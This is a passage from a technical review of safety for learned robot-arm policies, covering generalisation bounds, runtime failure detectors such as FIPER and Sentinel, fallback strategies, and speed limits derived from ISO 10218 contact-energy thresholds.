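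- $P_0$ is the distribution before tuning. Engineers have to fix it without using the $N$ environments.
- $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$ is the KL divergence, here between the policies before and after tuning. A large move gives more room to fit accidents of the training set, so it costs more.
- $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the training set was so unrepresentative that the bound is wrong.

The square root is therefore an upper limit on the generalisation error. Suppose $N = 500$, $\delta = 0.01$, the training failure rate is 2% and the divergence is 3. The logarithm is then 8.4, so the square root is $\sqrt{11.4/1000} = 0.107$ and the upper limit on the failure rate is 12.7%. With 2,000 environments, the limit would be 7.5%.

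The divergence could be very large if tuning changed every weight in a large network. Ren and colleagues avoided this by freezing the network after it had learned from demonstrations. For grasping mugs, they tuned only the distribution of ten numbers that the network takes as an extra input. They did this by running attempts in simulation and favouring values that led to success.

A tighter form of the bound guaranteed at least 93.0% success with 500 simulated mug environments. The policies succeeded in 98.4% of 500 more simulated tests, and in 74 of 75 attempts with real mugs. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) raised the guarantee to 94.6% by adding mugs from a generative model to the same set, and the real arm succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) applied similar bounds to software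 that predicts when a grasp will fail.

When new simulated cases are easy to generate, testing the controller on them gives a stronger guarantee than the PAC-Bayes bound. Eight failures in 500 tests (a 98.4% success rate) put the failure rate below about 3.5% with 99% confidence, half the 7.0% that the PAC-Bayes bound gives at the same confidence. The PAC-Bayes bound is most useful when examples are too scarce for engineers to set any aside for testing.

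### When the distribution changes

None of these bounds covers the shift loss, because the trial count and the PAC-Bayes formula apply only to new samples from the distribution that the evidence came from.

In Ren and colleagues' experiment with an arm pushing boxes to a target, the guaranteed success rate for the easier version of the task was at least 88.8%, and the rate in simulation was 93.7%. Three runs of 15 trials each on the real arm gave 80.0%, 86.7% and 93.3%, so two fell below the guarantee. They suspected imperfect depth images and small differences in dynamics between the simulator and the real arm. The combined result, 39 successes in 45 trials, is too small a sample to prove that the true rate on the real arm was below 88.8%. Even if it was, the guarantee would still be correct, because it applied only to the simulator. For the same reason, the good results with real mugs are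 encouraging but were not guaranteed by the theorem.

A small share of unfamiliar objects is enough to spoil a good bound. Suppose engineers have shown that the failure rate is at most $b$ for the distribution they tested, and that a share $q$ of real situations comes from outside it. The policy could fail in all of those, so the most they can promise is

$$F_{\text{real}} \le (1-q)\,b + q$$

With $b = 1\%$ and $q = 5\%$, the bound is almost 6%, and most of it comes from the unfamiliar 5%. More trials with familiar objects would barely change it. Nobody knows $q$ for an old glovebox, because nobody can randomly sample the contents of boxes that are still sealed. Majumdar and colleagues also derived a bound that allows the distribution to change by a limited amount, but it is much looser than the ordinary one, and engineers would still have to justify the limit.

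### Averages and rare harm

Even with no shift, a test with a good average result can miss rare, severe harm. Suppose one pick in 10,000 breaks the seal of the glovebox. A test of 300 picks would have a 97% chance of including no breaks, but an arm that makes 2,000 picks a day would break the seal about once every five days.

An average success rate may also not show which objects a policy fails with. A policy with 99% success may fail occasionally with every object, or it may handle 99 objects perfectly and drop the hundredth every time. The second policy is far more dangerous if that object is a flask of contaminated liquid. Engineers therefore need to test the most dangerous objects separately. This takes many more trials, since each object needs its own 300 to establish a 1% bound on its failure rate.

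Training can also target the bad cases. He and Xu describe methods that improve average performance over only the worst simulated settings, such as the worst tenth, rather than over all of them. They judge the resulting loss of performance worthwhile when the real conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences. These methods still depend on the simulator producing the bad cases.

### Combining simulated and real trials

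Because real trials are slow, Badithela and colleagues use simulated trials to get more out of them. They run the policy in many simulated scenes, and run $n$ scenes both in simulation and on the real arm. The paired trials show how far the simulator is off, and the software corrects the simulated average by that amount. In its simplest form, with $M$ additional simulated trials, the estimate of real performance is

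$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right)$$

where $f$ is a simulated score and $Y$ a real one. If the policy succeeds in 90% of the additional simulated trials, and in the paired scenes it succeeds in 88% of simulated trials but 80% of real ones, the correction is −8 points and the estimate is 82%. The estimate is right on average however biased the simulator is, provided that all the scenes come from the same distribution. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid for a small number of trials.

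The simulator reduces the number of real trials needed only if it predicts which scenes will go badly. If the real scores $Y_i$ and simulated scores $f_i$ have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the differences $Y_i - f_i$ have variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, which is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only when $\rho$ is above one half.

The experiments fit this pattern. Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 paired trials and a correlation of 0.72, the method reduced the real-trial effort needed for the same precision by over 25%. The saving was a little over 20% with a correlation of 0.59, and there was none with a correlation close to zero. However, the additional simulated objects came from a separate library and were chosen to resemble the real ones, so the experiments only approximate the condition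 the guarantee depends on.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate with simulated scenes reconstructed from real images, but replaces the pass-or-fail score with finer measures. These could record a rough grip or a near miss that a success rate leaves out.

Reducing the number of real trials by a quarter, from 300 to about 225, would be useful but would not make it practical to estimate the rates of rare events. More simulation makes the first term of the estimate more precise, but the correction still depends on the $n$ real trials. If an arm causes no hazard in those trials or in simulation, every difference between the real and simulated results is zero, as it would also be if the simulator could not produce the hazard at all. The upper bound on the rate of hazards that occur only on the real arm is still about $3/n$, however many simulated trials the engineers add.

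## Detecting unfamiliar situations while the arm runs

Engineers cannot test an arm on objects that nobody thought of, so they need to detect unfamiliar situations during operation, as the York team recommended. A runtime detector computes a score each time the policy produces a command and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Researchers usually judge a detector by the share of failed runs in which it raises an alarm and the share of successful runs in which it raises none. The average of the two is the balanced accuracy. A detector that always raises an alarm, or never does, scores 0.5. In most of these experiments, a failed run is one in which the arm failed its task, so a high score is not direct evidence that the detector catches hazards.

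### What detectors measure

Many detectors measure how far the current observation lies from the training data. Comparing raw images works poorly because a shadow can change thousands of pixels without affecting the task, so most detectors compare the policy's compressed versions of the images, called embeddings. A variant predicts the next observation and measures the prediction error, so it can also detect an object that looks normal but moves oddly.

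Other detectors measure the spread among proposed actions. Diffusion policies and the related flow-matching policies start from random noise, so running one repeatedly on the same image produces different action chunks. If the chunks differ widely, training has not produced a clear motion for that image.

A policy trained from scratch by reinforcement learning often has no such spread to measure, but engineers can train several policies and compare their actions. Eilers, Burton and colleagues describe this approach for agents in a simulated grid world in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*. They point out that disagreement can be harmless, since even well-trained agents will split between the paths to the left and right of an obstacle if both are equally good. They therefore subtract the disagreement found in the most similar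 familiar situation. Agreement can also mislead, because policies that all trained with light pellets may propose the same excessive speed for a heavy one.

Successive action chunks overlap in time, so a detector can also check whether they agree. If a policy plans 16 actions and the arm carries out eight before the next image, the last eight actions of the old chunk cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. A policy that switches back and forth between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right produces large differences between these two sets of actions. This method does not work for a controller that outputs one command per image, like that of Azimi and colleagues.

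A separate model, usually a vision-language model that receives video and a description of the task, can also monitor the arm's progress. It can detect when the arm moves smoothly and consistently to the wrong place, but it is slow.

### FIPER, step by step

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a method that combines a distance score with a score for the spread of actions. FIPER needs no examples of failure. It learns from 50 successful runs of each simulated task and 10 of each real one.

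The distance score uses random network distillation. Engineers create a neural network $g$ with random weights and never train it. They then train another network, $f$, to reproduce the outputs of $g$ on embeddings from the successful runs. During operation, the score for an observation $O_t$ is the gap between the two:

$$s_{\text{RND}}(O_t) = \lVert f(O_t) - g(O_t) \rVert$$

The network $f$ has learned to match the outputs of $g$ only for familiar embeddings, so the gap between their outputs tends to grow when the scene is unfamiliar. This makes the outputs of $g$ useful even though they have no meaning of their own.

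The score for the spread is the action-chunk entropy. For each image, the policy proposes between 30 and 256 action chunks. The software converts them to hand positions and, for each future time step, divides the space into cells. If a share $p_c$ of the proposals falls in cell $c$, the entropy of that time step is

$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

and the score is the sum over all the steps in the chunk. With 32 proposals, the entropy is 0 if they all fall in one cell, 1 if half pass to the left of an obstacle and half to the right, and 5 if every proposal falls in a different cell. Variance would be a worse measure here. Two tight groups on either side of a wide obstacle can have a larger variance than a shapeless cloud, even though both groups are sensible routes.

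A single unfamiliar image or a moment of scattered proposals often does no harm, so FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent steps. It raises an alarm only when both sums are above their thresholds at the same time, because an unfamiliar image may be harmless if the proposed motions agree, and scattered proposals in a familiar scene may reflect varied demonstrations. When Römer and colleagues required only one sum to be high, with the same kind of threshold, the detector caught every failure but also raised an alarm in 95% of successful runs.

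### What the threshold guarantees

Conformal prediction sets a threshold by ranking. Suppose engineers record the highest score in each of $M$ successful calibration runs. If a new successful run comes from the same distribution, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the $M+1$ places in the combined ranking. To keep false alarms below a chosen rate $\delta$, engineers set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest calibration score, with $k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$. Then

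$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{M+1-k}{M+1} \le \delta$$

With 50 runs and $\delta = 10\%$, $k$ is 46 and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5/51, or 9.8%. With ten runs, even setting the threshold at the highest calibration score gives a bound of 1/11, or 9.1%, so ten runs are too few to guarantee 5%. The bound also holds for FIPER's combined alarm, because requiring both scores to be high can only make alarms rarer.

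This guarantee limits false alarms only during successful runs in familiar situations. The calibration set contains no failures, so the guarantee does not limit how many failures the detector misses, and even a detector that never raises an alarm satisfies it.

Calibration runs should also be free of hazards, not just successful. A detector calibrated on successful runs that contained hazards, like those that Shan and colleagues recorded, would accept those hazards as normal. Similarly, if a bad reward has made the policy move the arm too fast in every run, the detector will accept the excess speed.

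FIPER's best-scoring threshold lacks the guarantee. It sets a separate limit for each time step, so every run has many chances to cross one. This threshold detected 91% of failures and raised no alarm in 65% of successful runs. A conformal threshold that also varies over time had the same average balanced accuracy, 0.78, but detected only 72% of failures and raised no alarm in 84% of successful runs. Its alarms also came later, at 47% of the maximum run length instead of 30%.

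Even the conformal threshold raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs, although its settings should have limited the rate to between 1% and 10%. The test runs included unfamiliar situations, which the guarantee does not cover. Römer and colleagues also trained and calibrated the detector on the same runs, but the proof requires separate runs for each.

### FIPER's results on five tasks

Römer and colleagues tested diffusion and flow-matching policies that had learned from demonstrations. The table gives the results with the best-scoring threshold.

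| Task | What changed | Failures caught | Successes passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort two blocks (simulated) | Block size, box positions | 75% | 57% | 0.66 |
| Stack blocks (simulated) | Block size, target position | 84% | 62% | 0.73 |
| Push a T-shaped object (simulated) | Size and shape of the object | 98% | 44% | 0.71 |
| Fold a rope into a pretzel (real) | Position and twist of the rope | 100% | 70% | 0.85 |
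| Push a chair under a table (real) | Starting pose of the chair | 100% | 93% | 0.96 |

FIPER did worst in the three tasks where an object's size changed, which are the tasks most like an arm encountering an unfamiliar object. The comparison is imperfect because those tasks were simulated, with 300 to 800 test runs each, while the rope and chair results come from 20 real-world runs each.

The average of 0.78 is also somewhat optimistic because Römer and colleagues chose the window lengths and threshold type that worked best across these same five tasks, though they did the same for the competing methods. The chosen windows were 25 and 50 steps long, but no chair run lasted more than 22 steps, so both scores in that task were running totals from the start of the run.

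### Other detectors and the policies they monitor

FAIL-Detect, which Chen Xu and colleagues published in 2025, also measures distance from familiar observations. It trains a flow model to turn random noise into familiar embeddings, then runs the model backwards on each new embedding. The score is the result's distance from the centre of the noise distribution, which should be larger for unfamiliar embeddings. In Römer and colleagues' tests, this score caught 55% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs.

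Agia and colleagues developed Sentinel for diffusion policies. It combines a check that successive plans are consistent with a monitor of task progress. The consistency check samples many action chunks at each step, measures the statistical distance between the overlapping parts of the old and new samples, and adds up these distances over the run. The progress monitor gives a vision-language model video, the task description, the time elapsed and the time limit. Sentinel raises an alarm if either part does, whereas FIPER requires both of its parts to do so.

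The consistency check and the vision-language model catch different failures. When the policy failed smoothly, for example by stalling or drifting away, the consistency check alone caught only 44% of failures, while the combination caught 93%. On the real chair task, the consistency check caught eight of ten failures, the vision-language model nine, and the combination all ten, with one false alarm in ten successful runs. With only ten failures tested, the combination's true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

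On the simulated T-pushing task, Agia and colleagues report a balanced accuracy above 90% for the consistency check, but Römer and colleagues measured only 71% on runs published by Agia's team. Römer's team summed the distances over a short window instead of the whole run. They argue that summing over the whole run detects failures largely because failed runs last longer, which makes the alarm accurate but late.

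SAFE (Gu and colleagues, 2025) monitors VLAs and needs examples of failure. It trains a small network to estimate the risk of failure from the numbers inside the VLA, then sets a conformal threshold that varies over time. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to both the training and the calibration data. It measured the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are true with the share of failures caught, averaged over nine threshold settings.

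On a real Franka arm with the VLA π0-FAST, the F1 score rose from 0.75 with SAFE to 0.81 with SAFECAST. With π0 it rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but both methods were weak with that policy. Raising an alarm in every run would be useless in practice, yet it would have scored 0.73 because more than half of the runs failed. Rajaprakash and colleagues also found that training the risk network in simulation and calibrating it on real runs worked better than using only their small set of real data. They do not claim that the conformal guarantee still holds when conditions change.

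Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *PATCH*, describe software that checks whether a change in the scene lies in the arm's way. The software projects the planned motion onto the image from an overhead camera and predicts how that part of the image should change. It ignores changes caused by the robot itself and raises an alarm if an unexplained change persists. They tested it on two real arms, one folding a towel and one placing a cup on a rack. Both arms ran imitation policies that output action chunks.

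PATCH caught 97% of lasting obstructions. It raised false alarms in 4% of cases with clutter outside the path and 7% of cases with a brief obstruction. A detector modelled on FIPER caught 86% of lasting obstructions and raised false alarms in 26% and 39% of those cases, respectively. PATCH can protect the task from interruptions, but it cannot replace a sensor that protects people, because the brief obstructions in the benchmark included a hand entering and leaving the work area, and an alarm for that hand counted as false.

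*RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) checks for unfamiliar relationships between pairs of objects, such as a gripper and a cup or a cup and a bowl. A depth camera supplies the shape and position of each pair. Before deployment, a vision-language model ranks which relationships matter at each stage of the task, so the detector can ignore the bowl while the gripper is still reaching for the cup. Without this filter, false alarms rose from 11.6% to 69.8% of successful runs.

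RAFAIL monitored a flow-matching policy on a real UR10e arm with a balanced accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 65.2% for action-chunk entropy alone. Two adapted versions of FIPER caught only 4% and 10% of failures. The policy has no single compact embedding, so Schneider and colleagues built one by taking averages or maxima, which may have weakened FIPER's distance score. A detector that works well with one policy therefore needs to be tested again with another.

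| Detector | Policy | Test | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | Diffusion and flow matching | Three simulated and two real tasks | 91% | 35% |
| FAIL-Detect's score | Diffusion and flow matching | The same five tasks | 55% | 16% |
| Sentinel | Diffusion | Real chair task, 20 runs | 100% | 10% |
| PATCH | Action-chunking transformer | 400 recorded clips from two real tasks | 97% | 5% |
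| RAFAIL | Flow matching | Three real tasks, 178 runs | 58.5% | 11.6% |

Only the two rows with the same five tasks are directly comparable. PATCH's figures refer to obstructions, not task failures. All the policies in the table learned by imitation.

### Harmless and dangerous novelty

In *Can you trust your Agent?* (2024), Haider, Roscher and colleagues tested detectors on a policy trained by reinforcement learning and measured hazards as well as task failures. A simulated arm had to pick up a box and move it to a target. The policy received exact positions and speeds instead of images, and it succeeded in 99 of 100 runs under familiar conditions. Haider and colleagues then changed the box in five ways and ran the policy 100 times with each change. They counted a run as hazardous if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than ten centimetres.

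One study compared three detectors. One measures the distance to the nearest familiar state, another predicts a sequence of states, and the third predicts the next state from the current state and action. An alarm counted as timely only if freezing the arm at that moment would still have prevented the hazard.

| Change | Successful runs | Hazardous runs | Preventable by freezing | Timely alarms, range across detectors |
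|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 83–98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 | 30 | 10–43% |
| Sphere instead of box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 58–81% |
| Box near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 67–92% |
| Box moving sideways | 44 | 68 | 27 | 18–32% |

All three detectors did well on the usual measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), averaging about 0.90. AUROC is the probability that a random moment from a changed run scores higher than a random moment from a familiar one. But it counts an alarm as correct in every changed run, including the 302 of 500 that contained no hazard.

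When Haider and colleagues counted only timely alarms, the detectors' average detection rates ranged from 52% to 65%. The detectors also raised an alarm in 81% to 85% of the runs that did not need one. Haider and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution detection does not show whether a situation is dangerous.

Agia found a similar problem with distance-based detectors when two simulated robots had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The policy succeeded in 41% of those runs, but all three embedding-based detectors raised an alarm in every successful run. The consistency check raised no alarm in 93% of the successful runs and caught 99% of the failures. This result and PATCH's low false-alarm rate for clutter outside the arm's path suggest that detectors separate harmless from harmful novelty better when they account for the planned motion.

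That remedy is harder to apply to a policy trained from scratch that outputs a single command. It also does not help when a smooth, consistent swing is unsafe only because the pellet is heavy.

### How many alarms are true

Published tests contain many failures, because researchers need them to measure detection. A working arm should fail rarely, which changes what an alarm means. Suppose a detector catches 91% of failures and passes 65% of successes, as FIPER did, and that 5% of runs fail. The probability that an alarm is true is

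$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.91 \times 0.05}{0.91 \times 0.05 + 0.35 \times 0.95} \approx 0.12$$

In 1,000 runs, the detector would raise about 46 true alarms and 332 false ones, and would miss four or five failures. If half the runs failed, 72% of its alarms would be true.

An operator who finds nothing wrong after seven alarms out of eight may start to dismiss alarms. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 35% to about 4.8%. FIPER's conformal threshold would raise the share of true alarms only to 19% and would miss 14 of the 50 failures. The real figures would depend on the job, since familiar work should cause fewer false alarms than tests full of unfamiliar objects.

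### How far the arm travels before it stops

An alarm also has to come early enough. If $t$ is the delay before braking starts, $v$ the speed and $a$ the deceleration, the stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 0.2 metres during a 0.2-second delay before it starts to brake. Braking at 5 m/s² adds 0.1 metres. The arm would therefore hit a hand or a glass wall 0.25 metres away, even if the alarm was correct.

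The delay includes the time to capture an image, compute the score and send the stop command. Waiting for consistent evidence adds more, such as 0.2 seconds for a rule that requires six suspicious frames from a 30-frame-per-second camera. Shorter windows reduce the delay but cause more false alarms. When Römer and colleagues used only the current step, the detectors raised false alarms in most successful runs.

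PATCH takes about 18 milliseconds to process a frame. The vision-language model that Zhou and colleagues tested took 2.85 seconds to respond, and sometimes its answer arrived after the arm had made contact. In Agia's tests, the average response took 14 seconds. Agia therefore uses the vision-language model only to detect slow failures such as stalling, and uses the faster consistency check to detect erratic motion.

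### Choosing a fallback

The choice of fallback determines how much harm an alarm can prevent. Haider and colleagues tested freezing the arm as a fallback by replaying each hazardous run and freezing one step earlier each time until the hazard disappeared. Freezing early enough, on average 10 to 20 steps before the event, could have prevented 151 of the 198 hazardous runs. With the moving box, it could have prevented only 27 of 68, so even a perfect detector that froze the arm would not have prevented most of those hazards.

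Stopping can be unsafe. An arm that freezes while pouring leaves the cup tilted, so the liquid keeps flowing. Hard braking can pull a heavy object out of the gripper. If the arm has trapped a person's hand, stopping may maintain the pressure, so the arm has to back away or release its force. In a glovebox, an arm that stops with a radioactive object in its gripper may have to hold it until someone can take over.

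The fallback therefore has to suit the stage of the task. An arm approaching an object can usually brake, but one carrying something may need to slow down gently and set it down, and one that is pouring should first turn the cup upright. Eilers and colleagues describe switching to a backup policy when the ensemble disagrees, but this helps only if engineers have shown that the backup works in situations where the main policy is unreliable. Some controllers check in advance that a safe braking motion exists.

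PATCH holds the arm still and keeps its grip. It then looks for a way to clear the obstruction, such as using a second robot or calling a person, and resumes the original task when the path is free. PATCH completed the task in 17 of 20 real trials, compared with six for the detector modelled on FIPER and three for the vision-language model. The FIPER-style detector correctly signalled the obstruction in 16 trials but recognised its removal in only seven, and a fallback that resumes work needs to detect both reliably.

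False alarms also trigger the fallback, so the fallback's own risks matter. In the 1,000 runs above, the arm would stop about 378 times. Suppose one stop in 100 makes the arm drop its load, and one failure in ten would otherwise have caused a drop. The stops would cause 3.8 drops and prevent up to 4.6 of the five drops the failures would have caused. If a third of the useful alarms came too late, the stops would prevent only about three drops, and the arm would drop fewer objects without the detector.

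### Properties that appear only after contact

If a plastic pellet and a uranium pellet look identical, a detector that uses images and joint readings gives them the same score before the arm touches them, so no threshold can separate them.

The rope task of Römer and colleagues shows the same limit. In some runs they twisted the rope around its own axis, which changed how it bent but could not be detected in the first images. The difference appeared only after the robot put down one end and the rope began to spring back. FIPER caught all the failures in this task, and a late alarm did little harm because a rope is light and soft. With a glass container, the first visible sign of a problem could be the container falling, when an alarm would be too late to prevent damage.

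In Haider and colleagues' experiment, the detector that predicts the next state gave timely alarms in 43% of the hazardous runs with the heavy box, compared with 10% for the detector that measures distance to familiar states. Each of the heavy box's positions was normal, but it moved abnormally in response to the policy's commands. Schneider and colleagues warn that RAFAIL can miss contact forces that have no visible effect. Römer and colleagues expect FIPER to work with touch sensors but have tested it only with images.

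A detector of hidden weight has to act after the grasp and before the fast part of the motion. Engineers could make the arm lift every object slowly for the first few centimetres, compare the measured force with the expected force, and set the object down if the two differ. This would work only if the sensors can detect the difference in weight, and it would not reveal a liquid that starts to slosh later or a surface that becomes slippery when wet.

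## Speed limits set for the worst-case object

The York team's third recommendation, a speed limit for the worst-case object, works whatever made the policy choose too high a speed. To set it, engineers decide which objects the arm could meet, calculate the highest safe speed for each object and each kind of harm, and take the lowest result:

$$v_{\text{lim}} = \min_{o \in O}\; \min_{h}\; v_h(o)$$

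Here $O$ is the set of objects, and $v_h(o)$ is the highest speed at which object $o$ does not cause harm $h$. The worst-case object is the one with the lowest $v_h(o)$, and it can differ between harms.

### Which objects count

The international standard for industrial robot applications, ISO 10218-2, counts the objects being handled as part of the machine, so assessing the arm alone is not enough. The worst object is not always the biggest. The introduction to the current edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), contrasts a small harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues.

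A factory can take the set of objects from its parts list, adding anything someone might foreseeably leave in the tray by mistake. Nobody has such a list for an old glovebox, so engineers have to work with ranges that extend to the heaviest object the gripper can lift, the sharpest edge, the most slippery surface and the most fragile material.

In each formula below, the safe speed falls as the object gets heavier, sharper, more slippery or more fragile. Engineers can therefore combine the worst value of each property into one imaginary object instead of checking every object. A limit that is safe for the imaginary object is safe for every object in the ranges. There may be no real object this bad, in which case the arm moves more slowly than it needs to.

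### From energy to speed

An arm that moves at speed $v$ and hits with mass $m$ carries a kinetic energy of $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$. If it traps a hand against a table, the hand cannot move away and has to absorb nearly all of that energy. If $T$ is the most energy the hand can safely absorb, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 \le T \quad\Rightarrow\quad v \le \sqrt{\frac{2T}{m}}$$

The mass $m$ is the reflected mass, which is the arm's effective mass at the point of contact. It depends on the arm's pose and the direction of contact, and is usually much less than the arm's total mass because the links near the base hardly move.

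Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive a more general formula. They model the flesh as a spring of stiffness $k$ that can safely take a force $F$, so that $T = F^2/2k$, and they let the body part recoil with its own mass $m_H$:

$$v \le \frac{F}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{m_H}}$$

In a clamped contact, where the body part is trapped, $m_H$ is effectively infinite and the formula reduces to the simpler one above. The safe speed is higher in a free contact, where the body part can move away. For a hand of 0.6 kg and a reflected mass of 4.26 kg, it is 2.8 times the clamped limit. A fixed limit has to hold wherever people put their hands, so it must be set for clamped contact unless the layout makes trapping impossible.

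### How much energy a hand can take

In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) collected permitted energies for SARA shield, their software for checking a robot's motion before the robot carries it out. The values for blunt contact come from the final draft of ISO 10218-2, and those for sharp contact come from two 2024 studies by Kirschner and colleagues, one on clamped contact and one on free contact. Thumm and colleagues also calculated a reflected mass of 4.261 kg for their Schunk arm at one contact point. The table combines that mass with their permitted energies for the hand.

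| What touches the hand | Clamped: energy | Clamped: speed, empty gripper | Clamped: speed, 2 kg object | Free: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt surface | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s | 0.40 m/s | 0.49 J |
| Sheet | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s | 0.19 m/s | 0.9 J |
| Wedge | 0.05 J | 0.15 m/s | 0.13 m/s | 2.0 J |
| Edge | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s | 0.08 m/s | 0.375 J |

For example, the limit for a blunt surface and an empty gripper is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.49 / 4.26} = 0.48$ m/s. The fourth column approximates the effect of the held object by adding its 2 kg to the reflected mass.

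Sharpness affects these speed limits far more than weight does, because a sharp object concentrates the force. The 2 kg object lowers each limit by about a sixth, while replacing a blunt surface with an edge lowers it by a factor of five. Weight alone would have that effect only if the reflected mass rose from 4.26 kg to 104 kg. In the spring model, halving the contact area halves the force that the skin can take, which halves the safe speed and quarters the permitted energy.

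The energy limits for free contact allow a wedge to hit with four times the energy of a blunt surface because the blunt limits are based on the onset of pain and the sharp ones on skin damage. The two are therefore not comparable. A cautious engineer would cap every free contact at 0.49 J, because a wedge can cause pain at energies well below those that damage skin.

None of these thresholds is exact. The sharp-contact studies used substitutes for the human hand, and Thumm and colleagues also apply the clamped values to the arm, chest and face. The pressure limits for blunt contact come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers slowly pressed on 100 adults until they began to feel pain. According to DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's accident insurers, the limits are set at the third quartile of those measurements. About three quarters of the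 measured pain thresholds were at or below the limit, so many people would feel some pain at a contact that the standard accepts.

The standard also assumes that the body can take at least twice as much force in a brief impact as under steady pressure. For the hand, DGUV gives a steady limit of 140 newtons, which doubles to 280 for an impact, and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. The impact limit gives $280^2/(2 \times 75{,}000) = 0.52$ J, close to the 0.49 J in the table. Zanella and colleagues recommend using the steady limit wherever clamping is possible. That would reduce the permitted energy for blunt contact to 0.13 J and the speed with an empty gripper from 0.48 to 0.25 m/s, though the edge would still have the lowest limit.

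### The standard's reduced speed

ISO 10218 has long used 0.25 m/s as a reduced speed for work close to people. Thumm and colleagues write that the final draft of the new edition treats any contact below that speed as safe. With their arm, it corresponds to

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4.26 \times 0.25^2 = 0.13 \text{ J}$$

This energy is well below the 0.49 J limit for blunt contact with the hand, but more than six times the 0.02 J limit for a clamped edge. It is also slightly above the 0.11 J that the draft permits for blunt contact with the face. At 0.25 m/s, an arm with a reflected mass above 15.7 kg would also exceed the blunt-contact limit for the hand. To be safe with a clamped edge at that speed, an arm would need a reflected mass below 0.64 kg.

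The new edition uses the same speed to define a low-risk, or Class I, robot. A Class I robot has at most 10 kg of moving parts, a top speed of 250 millimetres per second and a maximum force of 50 newtons (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025, *New standards for industrial robots*). These must be physical limits of the machine, not software settings. Every other robot is Class II.

The standard's test assumes a contact area of half a square centimetre, over which a force of 50 newtons produces a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre. That is below the pain threshold everywhere on the body. If the robot holds a metal strip that touches the skin over a tenth of a square centimetre, the same force produces 500 newtons per square centimetre, which exceeds DGUV's highest limit for any part of the hand, 300. Even a robot in the safest class can therefore injure someone with an object it is holding.

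For contact at higher speeds, the standard has a mode called power and force limiting, in which people may touch the moving robot as long as the force and pressure stay below the limits for each part of the body. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 2025 edition absorbed these rules from an earlier technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. The limits did not change, and they are in an annex that gives guidance rather than requirements. ISO 10218-2 also excludes the hazards of nuclear environments and of handling radioactive loads. Engineers working on a glovebox can use the contact limits but must address those hazards separately.

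### Objections to the standard's mass

To estimate the reflected mass, the standard takes half the mass of the arm's moving parts and adds the load. Zanella and colleagues recommend calculating it for the actual pose instead:

$$m_u(q) = \left(u^\top J\, M^{-1} J^\top u\right)^{-1}$$

Here $q$ is the set of joint angles and $u$ is the direction of the contact. The matrix $M$ describes the inertia of the joints, and $J$ converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. The formula is equivalent to applying a force of one newton to the contact point, calculating the resulting acceleration, and dividing the force by that acceleration.

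The two estimates can differ in either direction. Suppose an arm has 20 kg of moving parts and an empty gripper, so the standard's estimate is 10 kg and the blunt limit for the hand is 0.31 m/s. If the true reflected mass is 4.26 kg, the arm could safely move 50% faster. If it is 15 kg in another pose, the arm carries 0.74 J of kinetic energy at the permitted speed, 50% more than it should. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments that found the standard's estimate was often too strict but in some poses failed to capture effects that could hurt someone.

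A fixed speed limit must be based on the largest reflected mass in any pose and direction the arm can use. The 4.261 kg above applies to a single contact point, so 0.48 m/s is not a safe limit for that arm in general. Reflected mass becomes extremely large along the length of a fully stretched arm, because the joints can hardly move the hand in that direction. Engineers can exclude such poses by restricting the workspace, or limit the kinetic energy directly.

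### When a fast stop shakes the object loose

A sharp object is not necessarily hard to hold. For dropped objects, the worst case depends on weight and friction. Two fingers that each press with force $F$ can support $2\mu F$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. They have to carry the object's weight and also supply any upward acceleration $a$, so

$$2\mu F \ge m(g + a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \le \frac{2\mu F}{m} - g$$

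where $m$ is now the mass of the object alone. Braking during a downward move is an upward acceleration, so it pulls the object towards the floor just as a sudden lift would.

With $F = 40$ newtons and a 2 kg object, a friction coefficient of 0.4 permits an acceleration $a$ of 6.2 m/s². A coefficient of 0.25, which might describe an oily surface, permits only 0.2 m/s². If the arm must stop within 5 centimetres, the highest safe speed is $v = \sqrt{2ad}$, where $d$ is the braking distance. That gives 0.79 m/s for the first surface and 0.14 m/s for the second.

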